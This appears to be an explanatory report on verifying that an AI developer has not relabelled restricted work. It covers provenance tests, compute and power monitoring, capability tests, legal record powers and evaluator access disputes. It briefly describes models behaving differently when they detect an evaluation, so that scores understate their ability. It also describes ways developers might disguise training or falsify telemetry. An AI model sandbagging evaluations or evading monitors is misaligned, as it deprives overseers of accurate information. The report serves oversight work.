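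Developers normally start a new model from random numbers. Each layer has thousands of units, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers as long as their connections move with them. Training changes the units but doesn't normally rearrange them. If a team trains an old model further, unit 17 in a layer will probably still look more like the old unit 17 than like any other unit in that layer of the old model. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the closest match could be anywhere in the layer.

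The test therefore pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, and measures how well the pairs keep their original positions:

r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference in position within each pair. This is again the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position and is usually close to 0 if the models are unrelated.

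A p-value is the probability of getting a match at least this good if the two models were trained independently. The researchers can work it out without training any more models. Since every order of the units was equally likely at the start, they can shuffle one model's units at random and compare the two models again. If they make T shuffled copies and k of them match at least as well as the real model does, then

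p = (k + 1) ÷ (T + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled copies matches as closely, p is 1/100. For the position measure r, a standard formula replaces the shuffling, so p can be far smaller. The researchers then combine the results from all layers.

The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It identified all 69 related pairs. Comparing Llama 2 with four models derived from it gave p-values too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Comparing it with four models with separate origins, including the first Llama, gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88.

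Further training had little effect on the test's results. The test still linked Llemma, one of the related models, to Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

The researchers also checked for false positives by training two models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the pair at four stages with four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. So the test shouldn't identify two teams' models as related just because the teams used the same public data and recipe.

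Some changes to a model's structure after training can prevent the exact test from detecting its origin. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches corresponding units in the two models. It lacks the exact test's mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs were distributed much like true p-values. The result was almost zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. The second test can also identify which parts of a model came from an older one, which would help if a company had built an old component into a larger system.

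The researchers also applied the exact test to a real case, Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that had leaked from the French developer Mistral. The p-value against the Llama 2 model of the same size was again too small to represent, while two other models of that design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Mistral's model was clearly derived from Llama 2. Meta had released Llama 2 for other developers to build on, so the derivation alone doesn't make Mistral's model improper.

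### Testing a model through its answers

An examiner who can only send questions to a model can compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave both models the same random fragments of text and recorded which token each would put next. They avoided fragments such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would finish in the same way. The measure is simply

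μ = (fragments on which both models choose the same token) ÷ (all fragments)

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers measured how often the tested model agreed with a set of control models known not to be its parents. They counted it as derived from the suspected parent only if it agreed with that parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

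Suppose an auditor sends Tern 1,000 fragments, and Tern agrees with the closed team's last model on 520 of them and with the closest of ten control models on 430. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. That probability is well below 0.005 (0.05 ÷ 10), the strictest threshold under the correction.

The researchers tested the method on more than 600 public models. Of the models it flagged, 90% to 95% were derived from the parent it identified (precision), and it detected 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). The tested models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these rates may differ for the much larger models that leading developers train.

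Precision would also be lower at a company where only a few models are derived from the forbidden one. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others.

Extensive further training can make a derived model too different for this method to recognise, so the method is probably more fragile than a comparison of weights. False positives can arise when two teams train on similar data for the same specialised job. The result also depends on the controls, because an auditor who compared Tern only with general chatbots would find that it resembled almost any security model. The researchers also assumed that nobody had altered the model specifically to defeat the test.

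*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of the original model's training data to detect derived models. Models tend to memorize later material better, so a derived model should show some trace of the same order. An unrelated model should not, if the developer shuffled the data at random. The test gives exact p-values, but it needs the original training data, or at least the order of some of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. It can also require a great many queries. A regulator who expects to use the test should have the developer preserve the training order as part of the baseline inventory.

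### Common ancestors, reuse and purpose

When two models come from the same company, a very small p-value may be weaker evidence than it seems. Developers often build many specialised models from one base model, and two models with a common ancestor are not independent even if neither was built from the other. At Larkfield, the weights test might therefore link Tern to the customer service chatbot as well as to the forbidden model and the product security team's model.

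The auditor needs to know which of these Tern is closest to. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that could help. Its null hypothesis is that all the candidate parents are equally close to the model in question. Shuffling their distance scores shows how often chance alone would make one of them stand out as much as it does. If the forbidden model stands out from both the base model and the product security model, Tern probably came from it. If none of them stands out, the auditor has only confirmed that Larkfield's models are related.

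Proof that one model was derived from another doesn't show what the new model is for. The p-value might be just as small if Larkfield had retrained the forbidden model so that it could only suggest repairs. Unless the order required Larkfield to delete the old model and everything derived from it, the auditor would still have to find out what the new model can do.

A capability can also carry over to a new model whose weights have no link to the old model's. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even when a developer trained one on the other's answers. Training on another model's answers is a common and usually lawful way to make a smaller, cheaper model. At Larkfield, it could produce a new model that breaks into computers much as the old one did, and a weights test would correctly show that the two had started separately. If the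 auditor can get the experiment log, it should show where the training data came from.

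## Computing records and unexplained capability gains

An experiment log is only as complete as the developer makes it. Computing records give an auditor something to check it against, because every experiment takes time on a chip and a developer has a limited number of chips. In compute accounting, the auditor estimates how much processing the chips did, subtracts the jobs the developer has declared, and asks for an explanation of whatever is left:

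remainder = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) − declared jobs

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they run at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so in that time the chips do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

If the declared jobs add up to the same amount, Larkfield has accounted for its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use such a match to prove that it had not trained a model above some compute threshold. The developer would let outsiders verify every job without revealing its secrets, and would show that the jobs together used the data centres' whole capacity.

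Records will nearly always leave some computing unexplained, and most of it will have an innocent cause. Jobs crash, chips sit idle, and engineers run quick tests that nobody logs. An auditor who assumes 40% utilisation when the chips averaged 42% will underestimate the computing done by about 5%.

The developer and the auditor may also count differently. In training, a model first processes some data (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The software then works back through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out. The usual estimate is therefore

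training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To save memory, developers often discard the results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass, which raises the 6 in the standard formula to about 8. If Larkfield reported such a run using the standard formula, a quarter of the run's computing would be missing from the accounts even though nobody had hidden anything.

### What a 5% error can hide

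In the Larkfield example, a 5% error is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for a great deal of research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the published experiments for each innovation had used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip about as fast as Larkfield's. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, an early language model. Scher puts that amount at around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight of Larkfield's chips could perform in less than four days.

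The table compares several kinds of work with Larkfield's monthly total. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model come from the formula above, except that running a finished model needs only the forward pass.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Larkfield's month | Could a 5% error hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00001% | Yes |
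| Experiments behind the Transformer, the design most language models use | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0004% | Yes |
| Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% | Yes |
| Upper limit for about half of Barnett's innovations | 10²¹ | 0.01% | Yes |
| Training a new 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²³ | 8% | No |

Barnett's estimates leave out failed and unpublished experiments, so researchers must have used more computing than the table shows. But they had plenty of chips and could probably have managed with fewer. Barnett also looked only at open models and the initial stage of training, so the estimates may not apply to work on capabilities such as automated break-ins.

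Small experiments may become less typical. The computing used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost no computing. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the error in the example. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so a team that wants to use its results in a leading model eventually has to test them at a larger scale, where the work is easier to detect.

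Computing records can therefore reveal a large undeclared training run, or a breach of a computing cap if the excess is greater than the error. They can't rule out small experiments, further training of an existing model, or use of a model the developer already has. Tern, for example, needed only further training of the closed team's last model.

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's logs could measure electricity use instead, but would then have to accept a larger error. A meter measures energy, and the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work the energy readings would allow:

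largest hidden work = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overheads) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers hid extra work equal to 41% of an Nvidia A100 chip's peak capacity, and calculated a worst case of 116%. The worst case can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work. It fell to 5.9% only after they added several conditions, including that the auditor could observe the chip's clock speed from outside, which nobody can yet do reliably. On Larkfield's cluster, 5.9% of peak capacity would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the error in the example. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured single chips rather than a data centre.

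### When the accounts balance

Compute accounting is designed to find work that a developer has left out of its records, but relabelled work is usually in the records under a description that may be misleading. Larkfield logs every Tern job as "resilience testing", so its records could account for all the computing it used while the restricted work continued.

Baker and colleagues separate these problems by breaking verification into four claims:

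- The declared work ran as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is only as reliable as its weakest check. Compute accounting tests the claim that the known data centres did only the declared work. An auditor can test whether a job ran as described by re-running part of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The auditor picks two consecutive copies at random, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result closely matches the later one. Researchers have tested this only in a few experiments. Different chips give slightly different results, and a developer could write code to fool the check.

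If the check succeeds, the auditor knows which code and data produced the model. That could be strong evidence in Tern's case, because training data full of recorded break-ins would be hard to explain if the tool only suggests repairs. But the same data would fit Larkfield's own description, since resilience testing may well include breaking into the company's own servers.

Each of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose could in principle test all four claims. Three use hardware. Security features inside chips could log what the chips run, separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Chip features could eventually provide the most precise records, but developers might have to replace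 chips that aren't secure enough. Some interception devices and sensors could be added to existing chips, although small projects could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

The researchers think developers could get around the hardware layers until there is substantial further research. They also designed the system for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A renamed project with twenty engineers may never use that much computing power, in which case the auditor would have to rely mainly on the staff.

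### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses physical signals to work out what kind of job a chip is doing. The main aim is to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. This would help an auditor check, for example, a declaration by Larkfield that a group of chips only answered customers' questions.

Training differs from inference in two ways that leave physical traces. Its backward pass uses extra energy, and each step ends with an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power use briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update was the clearest sign of training.

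Other differences are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects arithmetic precision as a reliable sign, because developers sometimes train large models at low precision too. Monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing would be more direct, but the report estimates that developing this could take up to three years.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. When they disguised the training in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data, accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. A classifier trained on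 runs from one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but results were often much worse when it was trained on consumer chips and tested on data-centre chips, or the reverse.

These readings pass through software that the developer controls, so a dishonest developer could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by at least 28%. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the optimiser update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

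Both classifiers need examples of training to learn from. The monitor in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, needed only recordings of the work the operator had declared, and flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the test covered only one small model on one chip, and a company with hundreds of projects would have to record far more kinds of work.

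The original recordings must also represent the declared work accurately. If they leave out some of it, the monitor raises constant false alarms, which the auditor will notice. If someone runs training during the recording, the monitor may later miss training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors be present when the recordings are made and regularly test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

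### Why the signals don't show a project's purpose

None of these signals shows what a model is learning. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage, since a developer can share the readings without exposing its code, data or model weights. It also means that if Tern and the product security team trained models of the same size in the same way, their chips would produce nearly identical readings, even if only one project were breaking the order.

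The signals don't prove that a model has changed. Kimpson included a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update, and the monitor flagged all of it. The monitor also raised an almost continuous alarm during undeclared work unrelated to AI. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated power readings for whole data centres and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs by their regular rhythm. They warned that bulk processing with a finished model can have a similar rhythm.

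Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

Classification is more useful for some restrictions than for others. If an order forbade all training on certain chips, detecting training on them would come close to proving a breach. Larkfield's order forbids one kind of model and leaves the company free to train others, so most of the training an auditor detects will be lawful. Scher expects the same problem with most realistic bans on AI research.

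Auditors can learn more from the content of the work. Scher suggests that automated systems screen all inputs to and outputs from a developer's models. At Larkfield, the commands Tern sends to other computers, and the absence of human instructions between them, would be much better evidence than any power reading. Many AI companies already screen their models' use for prohibited activity, but it is hard to prove to an outsider that the screening covers every chip and that nobody has obscured the content.

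### Whether the purpose fits the scale

Another approach is to ask whether the stated purpose could plausibly need so much computing. The International Court of Justice did much the same in the whaling case when it compared the size of the hunt with the hunt's stated research aims.

Suppose Larkfield's product security team uses 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a month to check all the company's software for flaws, while Tern uses 6 × 10²² to test the company's servers. Tern is using 30 times as much computing for what sounds like a smaller job. There could be a good explanation, such as that Tern is training a new model while product security runs a finished one. The auditor should ask Larkfield to show how it arrived at Tern's amount, preferably with a plan written before the work began, and compare that amount with the computing used for similar testing elsewhere.

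This check works best when the stated purpose is narrow. If Larkfield had described Tern as general research on programming models, almost any amount of computing would have seemed reasonable. The check is also of little use for small projects. Tern's 6 × 10²² FLOP is 0.6% of the company's monthly total, so the auditor would notice it only by comparing individual projects.

### Testing for an unexplained gain

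An auditor can also look for the results of restricted work. If a developer has stopped working on a capability, its models shouldn't suddenly get much better at it. Scher proposes that outsiders test models repeatedly under an international agreement that limits computing and research. Any clear improvement would suggest that somebody had made progress in computing or research. Such testing is most useful where inspectors can see little of the development, although they still need access to the models.

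For Larkfield, the auditor could use the 50 test systems, of which the closed team's last model succeeded on 30. Suppose the company's main commercial model enters six of them on the day of the order, eight after three months and 21 after six months. The change from six to eight could easily be chance, but the jump to 21 is too large to be chance.

Larkfield may go on improving its models in general, so the auditor also has to estimate how much progress to expect:

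unexplained gain = measured score − score expected from declared work

The auditor can set the expected score by testing other developers' models that do about as well on general benchmarks. If those models enter 12 of the 50 systems on average, Larkfield's model has an unexplained gain of nine. The auditor should also check how much the other models' scores vary, because a gain of nine would mean little if some of them entered 20.

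The expected score is the weakest part of this calculation. Scher notes that researchers still can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, an auditor who predicted performance from chip-hours would have found a large unexplained gain, even though the main cause was more efficient training methods. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so even a correct prediction soon goes out of date.

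Repeated tests can miss a real gain because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of an evaluation. Scher writes that current testing methods aren't robust to this. If Larkfield's model did worse whenever it recognised a test, its scores could stay flat while its real ability rose. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model that has entered 21 systems can clearly do so. Repeated tests also can't measure a model that the developer never hands over.

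Even a real gain can have lawful causes. Larkfield may have released a better general model, given it better tools, let it work longer on each problem or adopted a method that another company published. The product security team's permitted work on finding flaws could also have improved the model's ability to exploit them. The score could rise even without a real gain if details of the 50 test systems leaked into the training data, so the auditor should keep some equivalent systems in reserve.

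Some of these explanations would rule out relabelling but not a breach of Larkfield's order. A general model might learn to break into computers even though nobody had continued the closed team's work. The regulator would then have to decide whether the order covers a capability that the company didn't set out to build.

Scher concludes that test results can show only that inspectors need to investigate further. If Larkfield has kept monthly copies of its model, the auditor can make that investigation much smaller by testing each copy to find out when the score jumped. Suppose the April copy enters nine systems and the May copy enters 20. The auditor can then ask for the computing records, code changes and training data from the month between them, and check whether any came from Tern.

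## Powers to demand internal records, and what auditors have been shown

Whether Larkfield must hand over a month of computing records depends on who asks. An evaluator working there by agreement sees what the agreement allows. A regulator can demand records, but only certain records, from certain companies, on certain suspicions. Legislators did not have renamed projects in mind when they wrote the main powers available in December 2026.

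### Legal routes to the records

| Route | Who may use it | What it reaches | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information under the EU's AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Documents and other information about a general-purpose AI model | The need to check whether the developer complies |
| Model evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The model itself, including source code | Insufficient documents, or a suspected risk to the EU as a whole |
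| FTC demand | The Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony | Suspected unfair or deceptive practices |
| Consent order | The regulator, often through an outside monitor or assessor | Whatever the order lists | The order itself |
| Lawsuit | Either side in the case | Records relevant to the claims | A case that gets past its early stages |
| Duty to preserve records | Courts and prosecutors | Records relevant to a case or investigation | A lawsuit the company should expect, or an official investigation |

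The Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers might well not cover Tern. It may be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The national authorities that enforce most of the Article 5 bans can demand documents and make unannounced visits under EU market surveillance law. These are the relevant powers for the call-centre company with the "fatigue monitor".

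The FTC's power depends on how a company behaves, whatever technology it uses. The agency can demand records without first proving a violation, but it has to go to court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The same power could reach some relabelled work, because a company that tells its customers it has stopped a line of work and then continues it may have deceived them, even if no law forbade the work.

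A consent order can go further because the company has already agreed to it. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook requires an outside assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor has to gather and test evidence independently and can't rely mainly on what managers say. If Larkfield's order had similar terms, its auditor could ask for Tern's experiment log without needing grounds for suspicion.

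States can also get records by suing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand records relevant to its claims.

All these routes fail if the records are gone. US law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant records. Both duties may begin too late, since a company that routinely deletes its logs after 90 days has probably done nothing wrong if nobody was investigating. The AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. That documentation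 describes the finished model and contains little about which teams worked on what.

A regulator writing a consent order can list the records it will want, such as experiment logs, monthly copies of models and a register of project names. It should also be careful about ordering deletion. Deletion of the kind the FTC ordered at Rite Aid protects customers but leaves an examiner with nothing to compare a later model against. Recording the old model's answers to a secret set of text fragments before the company deletes the model would let an examiner still run the answer-based provenance test years later.

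### What METR saw at Anthropic

Developers have voluntarily shown evaluators far more than any regulator is publicly known to have forced them to disclose. The best example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

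*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes headcount, which staff were credited with progress, training compute in many areas, counts of code changes and scores for unreleased models. This is close to what an auditor would need to trace a renamed project. METR also interviewed about 15 people. A developer can therefore open such records to outsiders without stopping work.

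But METR wanted growth rates for the whole company, and a project with twenty engineers would hardly show up in those. The interviews also left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR reported that its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an auditor who stops after the first batch of documents could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

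Readers of the published report saw much less. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

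This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged. A regulator would be in a better position if it could get the unredacted version, which runs to about 100 pages. thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena it, but that wouldn't recover anything Anthropic had kept from METR.

Seeing internal records can change a reviewer's conclusions. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

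Redaction was a much smaller problem in an earlier pilot, in which METR examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about how fast a company's research is moving is a trade secret, and evidence about a suspected successor programme probably would be too.

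In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to broader terms for a separate programme. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it agreed with the redaction.

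No other evaluator has terms as good as METR's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. The kind of review therefore matters when a company announces that outsiders have reviewed its work.

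### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers and was to place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

Apollo's task was to assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

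The agreement limited Apollo to those claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*. OpenAI chose which employees Apollo could talk to, though Apollo could propose names. OpenAI could withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal. An auditor tracing a renamed project under such a rule could still use a conversation as a lead, but would have to find the same fact in the records.

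In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and expressed disappointment at an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Another OpenAI employee described the disputed part as a frontier model's whole training run, according to El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*.

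Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI or Apollo Research is right about the scope of the audit. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that Apollo's access was insufficient and that it would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

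Both accounts may be accurate, since the largest run in a company's history is a single run. Evidence from that run might be enough to examine whether it encouraged subversion, but is much weaker evidence about everything OpenAI's models have done in internal use. It could be useless to an auditor looking for a relabelled project, because the project might be in any of the runs outside the agreed scope.

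### The White House accord

More companies will soon have external auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have both an internal team and an independent outsider check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee all three.

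The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight.

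Even a thorough audit under the accord needn't look for relabelled work. The external auditor assesses whether the safety controls operate properly, which they could do on a project that a consent order forbids, so Larkfield could sign the accord and pass its audit while in breach of the order.

### Scope, choice of auditor and payment

Suppose three of Larkfield's 500 projects continue the forbidden work, and the company lets an auditor examine 100. If the auditor picks them at random, the sample has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the three. If Larkfield picks them, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the auditor won't know what it is. A report that finds no forbidden work should therefore state who chose the sample. It should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get, as METR and Apollo are allowed to do at least in outline.

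The company also usually chooses the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for that choice, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Few organisations have both that independence and the necessary skills, which is why METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials in the Trump administration distrusted the best-placed evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters favour slower AI development. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". If companies respond by hiring auditors whom officials prefer, those auditors may know how to check accounts and procedures but not how to interpret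 a training log. But an auditor who wants AI development to slow down might be too quick to conclude that an ambiguous project is a forbidden one.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. METR avoids this conflict by relying on donations and refusing payment, though it accepts access and free use of models from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It still isn't fully independent, since a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back.

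Refusing fees may also keep an evaluator small. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, or just over two hours per project if spread evenly over Larkfield's projects. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's later team of six, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who rotate.

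A regulator could remove much of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company. The FTC has some of this control over Facebook's assessor, because it can approve and remove the assessor.

### Scher's catalogue of 28 checks

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, without deciding which research governments should restrict. The list covers secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue researchers with few resources. Some entries prevent violations rather than detect them.

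| Target | Number of checks | Listed first | Listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled workplaces |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Limiting chips to approved models |
| Spread of dangerous systems and knowledge | 3 | Stopping the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data |

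Within each group, Scher ranks the checks by priority, after informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as loss of privacy and the research still needed. The ranking is only a rough guide, and the first ten checks on declared organisations are nearly in alphabetical order, which may mean that many of them had similar priority.

Recordkeeping ranks tenth in that group. It should probably rank higher when the target is one known company under a consent order, because the baseline inventory and the crosswalk both depend on it. It does little against a secret state laboratory, which is very unlikely to submit its files.

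Pre-registration, seventh on the same list, deals with relabelling more directly than most of the others. It would require an organisation to file its research plans before starting work. Suppose Larkfield had filed a plan for Tern as a tool that suggests repairs, and Tern turned out to break into computers. Larkfield could no longer argue that the regulator had known about the work and accepted it. If Larkfield had filed an honest plan and the regulator had approved it, the mistake would be the regulator's. But researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review research plans in advance, but slowly, and Scher hopes automation would make such reviews faster.

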